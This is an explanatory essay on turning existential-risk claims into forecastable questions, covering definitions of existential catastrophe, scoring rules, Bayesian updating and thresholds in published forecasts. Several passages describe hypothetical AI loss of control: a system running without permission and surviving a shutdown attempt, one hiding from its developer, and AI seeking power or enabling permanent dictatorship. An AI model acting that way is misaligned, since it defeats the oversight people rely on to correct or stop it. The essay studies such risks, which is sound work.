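# How to Turn Claims About Existential Risk into Claims That Can Be Tested

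## What existential risk means, and what makes a claim about it forecastable

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would destroy most of the value or potential of humanity's future. Philosophers, forecasters and risk analysts use the term for asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), among other dangers, and some of them publish estimates of how probable such disasters are. These estimates are hard to check. Nobody has observed a human extinction, the dates at issue often lie decades away, and people who use the same words may have different events in mind. Compare two statements:

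- AI is an existential risk.
- Fewer than 5,000 humans will be alive at the end of 2100 because of AI.

The statement about 2100 specifies a population low enough to stand for extinction, a date and a cause. A count of the people alive in January 2101 could show it to be false, and until then people can give it a probability, such as 0.1% or 40%. The shorter statement has no number or date, so two people can both accept it even if one thinks the statement about 2100 is several hundred times more likely than the other does.

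### A category built around stakes

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks on a grid by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, with an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Probability is a further dimension that can be added to the grid.

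Later definitions changed the wording more than the idea. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote of "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development, and again treated probability as a separate dimension. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted from his book in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape as the kinds of existential catastrophe.

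The category has a practical purpose. Bostrom argued that people learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and wars by trial and error, which fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to try again. An asteroid and an engineered virus work differently and may have very different probabilities, but either could be such a disaster. The 2013 paper adds a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only killing everyone also prevents all later human history. He believed most people would think the opposite.

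When risks are grouped by their stakes, even a very improbable one can count as existential. Physicists now know that the first atomic test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk because some people at the time gave that outcome some subjective probability. He includes nuclear war because nobody can be sure it would not exterminate humankind. Calling something an existential risk therefore means that its worst outcome would be global and terminal, and that this outcome cannot be ruled out on present knowledge. This definition excludes some disasters, such as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which Bostrom leaves out because humanity's potential would survive it. But two people can agree that something is an existential risk even if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the other at one in two.

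One can be wrong, then, about whether a given danger counts as an existential risk, but the category itself is only more or less useful, not true or false. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) accordingly presents *Concepts of existential catastrophe* as a survey of "plausibly useful definitions". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that events of mass suffering on a planetary scale fall into a lesser class. No measurement could settle that objection, because it concerns which disasters should be grouped together and given attention. Evidence can, however, support or undermine a forecast of how many people will be alive in 2100.

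### The parts of a forecastable claim

A forecastable claim has a stated outcome, a time period and a way to settle it, so a person can assign it a probability. Written out in full, it has seven parts.

| Part | What it fixes | In the statement about 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The kind of event | A fall in the number of living humans |
| Threshold | How much of it counts | Fewer than 5,000 |
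| Cause | What must have brought it about | AI |
| Window | The period in which it must happen | Up to the end of 2100 |
| Condition | What must hold for the claim to apply | None |
| Resolver | Who decides, and on what evidence | Missing |
| Probability | How likely it is | Missing |

So even the longer of the two opening statements is incomplete. It still needs a probability and a person or body to decide whether AI was the cause.

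Draft forecasting questions often fail to define the outcome precisely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sketches a chain of questions about AI. An early one is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a test of software engineering, by 2030, and another is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045. Both have thresholds that an outsider could apply. The chain ends with "AI causes existential catastrophe by 2070", which specifies a cause and a time window but doesn't define "existential catastrophe", so two honest judges looking at the same world in 2070 could disagree about whether one had occurred.

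The condition is easy to overlook because most published claims don't state it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, point out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do about it, and so in part on the estimate itself, because a high estimate may prompt efforts that make the catastrophe less likely. They read the claims they review as assuming roughly "business as usual", with people working about as hard against the risk as they did when the estimate was made. Two forecasters could agree about every mechanism and still report different probabilities if one expects governments to react and the other assumes efforts will stay at their present level.

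The probability can take several forms. Rowe and Beard's example of a quantified estimate is an annual chance of 1 in 10 million for an extinction-level asteroid impact. This is the probability of the impact, and it is a further claim that extinction would follow. A semi-quantified estimate is looser, such as 90% confidence that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. The upper end of that range is 7,000 times the lower. Calibrated words are also semi-quantified estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability between 0 and 10%. Rowe and Beard warn that readers in politics and the media tend to reduce such ranges to a single figure by taking the middle or one of the ends. An upper end of 7% a year is a reason to give the risk more attention, but other readers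 see a wide range and conclude that so little is known that they may ignore it.

A precise number is not always necessary. Someone deciding which of two dangers to work on first needs only to rank them, and groups that want to cooperate may need only a bound they all accept. Precision matters most when the figure enters a cost-benefit calculation.

### Three meanings of "testable"

Arguments over whether claims of this kind can be tested often run three questions together.

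One test is whether the claim is observable, meaning that a person could detect some difference in the world depending on whether it was true. A claim about permanent loss may fail this test, unlike the head count. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world and seems certain to last. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, an observer soon after the takeover could not be sure that one had occurred, because the regime might yet fall. Waiting would make the observer more confident, but some doubt would remain as long as the definition included permanence.

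Some observable claims cannot be scored in time, that is, while somebody can still use the result. The statement about 2100 fails this test because its deadline is more than seventy years away, and if it came true, hardly anyone would be left to score it. Rowe and Beard quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said in 1983 that theories about the end of the world do not allow experimental verification, "or at least, not more than once". Karger and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve within a year or two are easy to score, but people can dispute their bearing on the eventual catastrophe. Questions that plainly matter may resolve only after decades, when it may be too late to act. Karger and colleagues recommend using a mixture of both.

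The remaining question is whether anything people can find out now would raise or lower the claim's probability. This requires much less than a settled outcome. For example, some physicists have speculated that a particle accelerator might set off a process that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays collide in nature at energy densities far above those that accelerators reach, which is evidence against the claim. Bostrom calls this argument reassuring, but adds that something other than energy density might matter, in which case the natural collisions would be a poor guide, so the evidence lowers the probability without bringing it to zero.

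A claim can have some of these three properties without the others. The APPS question has all three, though a programming score may be weak evidence about human survival. The claim about 2100 is observable and open to evidence but not scorable in time. A claim about a dystopia that never ends may be open to evidence but neither observable nor scorable in time. Critics who call theories of doom unfalsifiable can be right that the theories can't be scored in time but wrong that no evidence bears on them.

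### Probability, scoring and evidence

Rowe and Beard distinguish two ideas of probability. For a frequentist, a probability is an objective fact about how often a kind of event occurs, drawn from past observations. On the Bayesian or subjective view, it is a judgement of how likely something is, given what a person knows. A traveller who gives a 5% chance that the stove at home is still on is using the subjective kind, because the stove is either on or off and the 5% describes the traveller's information. Rowe and Beard report that almost all scholars of existential risk accept the subjective view, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Some subjective judgements are still better than others. Bostrom has in mind the credence that "an ideally reasonable observer" would hold on the available evidence, and real people can fall short of that standard.

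A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to get a starting estimate, or base rate. For example, someone judging whether tonight's train will be late could look at the same train over the past year, which was late on 30% of days, or at all trains on the line, 15% of which were late. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different base rates. No such set exists for human extinction, so analysts use related ones, such as natural extinctions, volcanic eruptions or nuclear near misses. They then have to judge how relevant those cases are to human extinction.

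Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. To check a weather forecaster, we can take a hundred days with a 30% forecast of rain and count how many were wet. But good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does little to help people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

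Proper scoring rules also reward telling the wet days from the dry ones. Such a rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Some authors add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score, so a forecast of 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes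 80% and says so expects a score of 0.16, and exaggerating to 100% raises that to 0.20.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

Log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are again better in this form. The same 80% forecast scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. The two rules behave very differently for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Karger and colleagues list the choice of scoring rule among the main problems for tournaments on existential risk for this sort of reason. Many of the probabilities are below 1%, and if a rule hardly separates them, people have little reason to think hard about which to report.

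Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbours are on holiday, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then notices that their car is gone. There is a 90% chance the car would be gone if they were away, and a 30% chance if they were at home, because they sometimes drive to the shops. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises her odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If the car were equally likely to be gone either way, the ratio would be 1 and her probability would stay at 20%.

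The same arithmetic shows that a record without disasters is weak evidence about small probabilities. Suppose a pessimist gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, an optimist gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The chance of that outcome is about 37% if the pessimist's figures are right and about 90% if the optimist's are, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.5 in the optimist's favour. Someone who initially thought the two sets of figures equally likely to be right should now put about 71% on the optimist's, so the tenfold disagreement remains largely unresolved after a hundred outcomes.

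## Choosing the outcome: extinction, collapse or lost potential

To give existential risk a probability, we have to say which event we mean, and people who study it don't agree on that. All of them include human extinction, and most also include outcomes that would be about as bad but leave people alive. Greaves gives three examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation; an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world; and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people for the rest of human history. She compares several definitions that might cover such cases. Anyone writing a forecasting question based on one of these definitions also needs to know whether a person could tell that the event had happened.

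### Premature extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves rejects it for two reasons. First, humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, a species can go extinct without any loss. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torres (2015) imagines that natural selection turns humans into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species over millions of years. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but Torres thinks the change looks desirable.

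Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. If our descendants live well on other planets, no catastrophe has occurred, and if everyone from Earth dies, the survival of unrelated aliens doesn't make up for it. Another of Torres's scenarios raises a difficulty for this broader wording. Somebody copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, and the copies multiply, become far more intelligent than humans, kill everyone, settle the cosmos and live happily. Under the broader wording, this is not a catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived. Greaves accepts that replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Torres thinks the killing plainly should count, and suggests defining the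 threatened group as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This definition gives Torres's preferred answer in both scenarios, but the answer then depends on who "we" are.

The narrow wording is much easier for a forecaster to use. A count of living humans can settle whether *Homo sapiens* has died out, and if the deadline is within the next century or so, any extinction before it would count as premature. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, limits his review as far as possible to "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" He notes that a catastrophe could still end the species if it left a few survivors who could not sustain themselves or reproduce. The broader wording requires more than a head count. If AI systems had replaced humans, a judge would have to decide whether those systems were sentient, and there is no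 agreed test for that.

Asking only about extinction can miss the event that does most of the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. On the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime did most of the damage long before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean, because everyone understands the term.

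### Loss of realised value

Greaves next considers events that cause the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition depends on how things actually turn out, so a dictatorship is a catastrophe if it ruins the next million years but not if it falls after a decade, even if the first day looked equally hopeless in both cases.

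A trivial act with terrible results is a troubling case for this definition. Suppose a woman helps a stranger across the road. The delay slightly changes when various people meet and have children, and through a long chain of such accidents a permanent dictatorship takes over the world a century later. On this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that a little strange but not clearly wrong. It doesn't mean anyone should spend money on preventing the act, since nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help was equally likely to end in disaster.

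Counting only the harm that is part of an event itself, such as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami, would exclude the road crossing, but Greaves points out that it would also exclude the central cases. Most of what is lost in an early extinction is the future that would have followed, which is not part of the event itself. Requiring the loss to be a predictable result of the event works better, but a definition that depends on what people could predict is close to one based on expected value.

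No observer could settle a question written in these terms. As the takeover example in the previous section showed, people living under a new world regime can't be sure that it will last. Waiting a century would rule out only the regimes that fell within that century. Anyone judging the question would also have to compare the actual future with the one that would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Torres objects that requiring strict permanence gives odd results even with unlimited time, because a civilisation that was crippled for a billion years and then recovered would not count as having suffered an existential catastrophe.

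### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, a definition that can be applied without knowing how history ends. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Their example was a world dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If the definition required permanent loss, a later escape would mean that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe, even though it was the kind of event people should have tried to prevent.

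Greaves gives a more exact version, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is still a chance of about 1% that people will overthrow it. To decide whether the takeover is a catastrophe, her test compares two losses:

expected value lost through the event > α × expected value lost through immediate extinction

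Here α (alpha) is the "large fraction", a number below 1. Suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover and extinction is worth 0. If people overthrow the regime, the future is worth 100 again, and if they don't, it is worth 5. The expected value after the takeover is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

so the takeover has cost 94.05. With α at 90% the loss only has to exceed 90, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe. With α at 95% it has to exceed 95, and the takeover is not one. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and she considers some vagueness desirable because the concept itself is vague. That is acceptable in a philosophical discussion. But two people who bet on whether an existential catastrophe will happen need to agree on the number first.

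In *How would you define "existential risk?"*, Linch (2021) asked members of an online forum for a more precise definition than Bostrom's. One replied that people's estimates would probably change little whether the threshold were 75% of potential or 99%. This is plausible for somebody who expects most existential catastrophes to be extinctions, which meet any threshold, but less so for somebody who worries mainly about bad regimes, since the losses from those regimes could fall anywhere on the scale.

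People who agree on α can still disagree about whether a catastrophe has taken place. If one person gives the resistance a 1% chance and another gives it 6%, the second calculates an expected value of 10.7 and a loss of 89.3, so at a 90% threshold only the first concludes that a catastrophe has taken place. They would also disagree if both accepted the 1% but one thought life under the regime was worth 10 instead of 5, because that person would calculate a loss of 89.1.

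Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that catastrophes of this kind can be reversed. If the resistance wins, expected value rises from 5.95 back to 100, which they call an "existential eucatastrophe". If the regime instead closes off the last chance of escape, they count that as another existential catastrophe, because humanity loses most of its remaining expected value. But the loss is that large only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If it is worth 0, closing the escape route lowers expected value from 1 to 0. If it is worth 5, expected value falls from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%, well short of any threshold Greaves suggests.

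All these calculations need probabilities, and Greaves uses a case called "Secret lock-in" to show that it matters whose probabilities they are. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope that it will overthrow the regime in their lifetimes. But the regime's AI technology has made its rule permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else might keep this false hope for the rest of human history. If they did find out, the catastrophe would intuitively still be the takeover, and they would only have learned that it was permanent.

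A simple use of probability gives a different answer. Suppose people under the regime think there is a 10% chance that it is permanent and the future is worth 5, and a 90% chance that they will win and the future is worth 100. The expected value is then 90.5. When they learn that the regime is permanent, the expected value falls to 5, a loss of about 94%, so at a 90% threshold the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this result by considering only what the discovery would cause. Learning that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so on her preferred calculation the expected value stays at 90.5. This calculation uses counterfactual imaging instead of conditioning, the ordinary way of updating a probability on new information.

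Her calculation uses evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities that the available evidence supports. These change as the evidence changes, which makes past events hard to judge. If everyone has known since 2010 that a regime's takeover is permanent, then the probabilities in 2023 already include that fact, and the takeover no longer reduces expected value. One natural solution is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had just before it.

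Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which don't depend on what anyone knows. In Secret lock-in, the objective chance of recovery falls at the takeover, and the later discovery doesn't change it. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, so no event could change the future's expected value. Greaves considers using the chances that appear in higher-level descriptions of the world, such as the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads. President Kennedy used a chance of this sort when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. However, it is unclear which level of description is right, so Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities.

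A judge can't observe either kind of probability. To decide in 2100 whether humanity had lost 90% of its expected value, a judge would need to estimate how the rest of history was likely to go, with and without the event. The judge would then be resolving one forecast with another that they couldn't check. In Secret lock-in, even a careful judge with all the public evidence might conclude that the regime was likely to fall.

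Greaves gives one more counterexample to a pure expected-value definition, though she admits it is unrealistic. In "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people during the 21st century, more than the total expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all for their whole lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in human extinction. But the dangers people actually worry about would make the whole future worse. Her preferred definition therefore requires a permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning that the outlook stays poor from every later date. The sadist's crimes don't qualify, because from 2200 onwards the future looks as good as it would have without them. Requiring permanence makes the definition fit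 real concerns better, but it also brings back a condition that nobody can check at the time.

### Loss of potential

Most of the literature uses Bostrom's or Ord's definition, both of which refer to humanity's potential. Greaves considers the two essentially equivalent. Bostrom mentions extinction separately, but Ord doesn't need to, since an extinct species has no potential. Ord also uses "humanity" to mean roughly what Bostrom means by intelligent life from Earth.

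Bostrom and Ord differ more in how they explain potential. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes extinction and every other permanent failure to reach what he calls technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Progress that levels off too early is therefore on the list. Ord deliberately does not define how the possible futures determine humanity's potential. He also leaves the thresholds vague, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. However, he counts only events that destroy most of humanity's potential and leave hardly any of it.

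Greaves considers three precise meanings of "potential". The first is the value of the best future still possible. The dictatorship with the 1% escape route is a counterexample, because the takeover leaves the best possible future as good as before, so no potential is lost. The second is expected value, which gives the definition already discussed. The third is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this too, since people fear a permanent dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to act well. She concludes that a loss of potential, properly understood, is a loss of expected value, and that the term "expected value" is less confusing.

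Measuring lost potential against the best possible future can also make a very good outcome count as an existential catastrophe. A participant in the discussion that Linch started imagined an event that locks humanity into an astronomically good future worth only a small percentage of the best possible one. He thought it felt wrong to say that people in that future had been through an existential catastrophe, and suggested setting the threshold at a fixed amount of value instead of a percentage of the optimum.

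Lost potential can also be invisible. Ord writes that if humanity could do far better than it does now, anything that locks in the present state, such as giving up technological progress for good, would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at once, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. An observer might see no deaths and no fall in production on the day humanity gave up progress.

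### Who decides what the potential is

Torres argues that no "facts of the matter" could settle a dispute about potential. A transhumanist may think that humanity fulfils its potential by using technology to move beyond present human nature, while an anarcho-primitivist may think that it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of economic output. They could all look at the same world and disagree about whether humanity had lost its potential.

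In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp develop this into a criticism of the whole field. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they suspect that few people would accept this. Ord's wording appears more neutral, but they object that his book still describes humanity's potential largely in terms of settling space and enhancing human nature. They add that leaving values unstated makes them harder to challenge. They also find the definitions too ambiguous for a repeatable risk assessment, because nobody has specified how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to last.

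In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield replies to a later book in which Torres makes a similar charge. Belfield concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but denies that they apply to newer work such as Ord's. Bostrom finds a technologically mature future desirable, but Belfield argues that Ord's definition does not commit anyone to such a future. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its potential.

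Cremer and Kemp answer that people can't put off the question of value in this way. To safeguard humanity's potential, people must already know which futures are worth protecting and which are dystopias. Cremer and Kemp grant that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many futures that people might reasonably want, but they expect much more disagreement beyond such cases.

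Belfield's reply seems right about what Ord's definition commits people to, but it doesn't make the definition easier to test. A forecaster can't estimate the chance that humanity will lose its potential by 2100 if the meaning of "potential" depends on a discussion that hasn't started.

The disagreement involves population ethics as well as technology. Population ethics deals with how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so early extinction is enormously bad because it prevents so many good lives. Greaves notes that this conclusion is less clear on person-affecting views, on which the value of an outcome depends, roughly, on how it affects particular people.

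Suppose a virus makes everybody sterile and does no other harm. Two people agree on all the facts, including that those now alive will live out their lives and will be the last generation. One holds the total view and values the remaining lives of present people at 1 and all later lives at 99, so she thinks the virus has destroyed 99% of the future's value. The other counts only effects on people who already exist. He thinks immediate extinction would destroy value of 1, and the virus destroys perhaps 0.3, through the sorrow of childlessness and the hardship of growing old with nobody younger to help. This 30% loss is below any threshold that Greaves suggests. She concludes that an existential catastrophe has occurred and he concludes that it hasn't, and no further observation could settle their disagreement.

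Some people go further and doubt that extinction would be bad at all, either because they prioritize preventing suffering over happiness or because humans do so much harm to animals. Greaves's test fails on these views because it uses extinction as the benchmark. Suppose somebody values the future at −10 and extinction at 0. Extinction is then a gain, so the loss from it is −10. With α at 90%, any event with a loss greater than −9 counts as an existential catastrophe, including an event that changes nothing. Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. People who disagree need another benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

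### Asking about several outcomes separately

Of the definitions Greaves surveys, only those based on extinction are purely descriptive, meaning they use no evaluative terms such as "value" or "desirable". Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. She is unconvinced that the general concept needs one, but she recommends "going descriptive" to focus on the important cases. This means replacing an evaluative term with a description of the real-world events one believes it covers. People with different values or beliefs about the world may think the description misses some of what matters.

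Cremer and Kemp propose a similar separation for the whole field. They would study the causes and probabilities of global catastrophes and human extinction scientifically, and treat the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society as separate, more philosophical subjects. One reason is that readers confuse the categories. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his term covers much more than extinction.

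An observer could settle a question about extinction, but a forecaster who asks only that question omits outcomes that many people fear as much. Asking about lost potential would cover those outcomes, but no observer could settle the answer. The practical compromise is to ask several descriptive questions instead of one evaluative question.

| Feared outcome | What to ask about | What the answer leaves open |
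|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Whether the number of living humans falls below a stated figure | Whether humans have successors, and whether these are sentient |
| Collapse without recovery | Whether world population or production stays below a stated share of its former level for a stated number of years | Whether civilisation recovers later |
| Permanent world dictatorship | Whether one regime governs nearly everyone for a stated number of years | Whether the regime ever falls, and how bad life under it is |
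| Permanent stagnation | Whether a chosen measure of technology stops improving for a stated number of years | Whether progress resumes, and whether its absence is a loss |

People who disagree about population ethics or space settlement can all answer these questions and then decide for themselves how much the answers matter. The choice of questions still reflects somebody's values, but it does so openly. A critic who thinks stagnation would be harmless can ignore the question about stagnation and use the others.

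Adding the probabilities of these outcomes can overstate the chance that at least one will happen, because they may occur together. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance by some date, collapse 3% and dictatorship 2%. The chance of at least one is 6% if no two occur together, but could be as low as 3% if extinction and dictatorship happen only when collapse does too. Some overlap is likely, because a population on its way to extinction could meet the conditions for collapse first.

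The combined figure also differs from the probability of an existential catastrophe, because some of the dictatorships and collapses it includes would end. To estimate that probability, the forecaster also needs to estimate how likely such an outcome is to be permanent. Suppose she gives a 2% chance that a world regime will arise and last for fifty years, and a 30% chance that a regime which has lasted that long will never fall. The chance of both is 0.6%. Somebody who agrees about the 2% but puts the second figure at 90% arrives at 1.8%. Observers can eventually check whether such a regime arose and lasted fifty years, but they can't confirm that it will never fall. Writing the two estimates separately at least shows that the forecasters disagree only about the second.

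The questions in the table don't cover some feared outcomes. Ord describes dystopias that their inhabitants might want, such as a world that never recognises some serious form of injustice and so continues it forever. Such a world could have a large population, a growing economy, many competing governments and steady technical progress, so every question in the table would resolve as "no". Ord also imagines people deliberately replacing themselves with machines that can't feel, without realising that the machines are worth much less. A count of living humans would detect the replacement, but the count would be the same if the machines had rich and happy lives.

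## Writing the question: threshold, window, cause and resolution

Decision analysts, who help people make choices under uncertainty, have a test for whether a question is clear enough to forecast. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument, but has no judgement of her own, could answer it without first asking what it meant. Ron Howard, a founder of the field, called this the clarity test and wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that it "makes sure we know what we are talking about". Many people know it as the clairvoyance test.

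It is essential that the clairvoyant makes no judgements. She can count the dead or find out whether a parliament passed a law, but she can't decide whether a war was "major" or a regime "oppressive", because nobody has told her what counts as either.

### Repairing a vague sentence

In September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned of human extinction, others in the field publicly agreed with him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that one of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is clear enough as a warning, but the clairvoyant could not say whether it came true.

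| Christiano's words | What the clairvoyant would ask | One possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful risk | How probable is it? | A 5% chance |
| Loss of control | Who loses control of what? | An AI system runs without permission on other people's computers, and its developer tries to shut it down |
| Catastrophic | How much harm? | At least a million people die because of it by the end of 2029 |
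| Irreversible | Nothing | The system is still running a year after the attempt |
| The very near term | Which dates? | The attempt takes place in 2027 or 2028 |

A clairvoyant could tell whether an outcome is "irreversible" because she can see the whole future. A human judge in 2030 can't, so the word still needs a definition that the judge could apply then. Question writers therefore have to check that a question can be scored in time, as well as that it passes the clairvoyance test.

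The numbers are only illustrations, and Christiano might reject every one of these repairs. He might be worried about a takeover in which nobody dies, or about a system that hides so well that no developer ever tries to shut it down, and both would resolve as "no" under the repaired sentence. His objection would still make what he expects clearer than the original sentence did.

The phrase "because of" still fails the clairvoyant test, since the question doesn't define what it means for people to die because of an AI system. Published forecasting questions have the same problem.

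### Thresholds in published questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. They defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, so that the question could be resolved without confirming that everyone had died. The institute used the 10% figure again in a spring 2026 survey about the chance that AI would kill at least that share of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr reprinted in Greek.

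In this short form, the catastrophe threshold leaves open whether ordinary deaths count. Roughly 0.75% of people die each year in normal times, or almost 4% over five years. If those deaths count, a disaster has to kill only another 6% or so to reach the threshold. A question about a single cause avoids this problem, since nobody would blame AI for deaths from old age. But a question about catastrophes of every kind needs to specify that only deaths beyond the normal number count.

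Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, has used population decline instead of deaths. In the question Hadshar cites, a failure of AI has to reduce the human population by more than 10%. World population currently grows by about 4% in five years, so if births continued as usual, a disaster that killed 10% of people over five years would leave the population only about 6% smaller. That disaster would be roughly at the tournament's threshold but well short of the one on Metaculus.

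Metaculus also has a set of linked questions about global disasters, the Ragnarök series. At one time, forecasters gave a 1% chance that more than 95% of humans would be killed by 2100, and a 2% chance that humans would be extinct by then. These figures look contradictory because extinction would mean losing more than 95% of humans. Different people may have answered the two questions, or some forecasters may have been thinking of an extinction in which nobody is killed, for example because people stop having children. The clairvoyant would treat "killed" and "extinct" as different conditions, but readers comparing the two forecasts might not notice the difference.

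Other well-known estimates use thresholds that are further apart. Hadshar lists the tournament's figures next to a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which put the chance of superintelligent AI killing one billion people by 2100 at 5%. The same column includes a report by Joseph Carlsmith, which put the chance that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways by 2070 and do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage at about 14%. A trillion dollars is about 1% of what the world produces in a year, so an event could meet that threshold without killing anyone. Hadshar explains these differences in notes, but if someone copied only the percentages, they would look like conflicting estimates of the same event.

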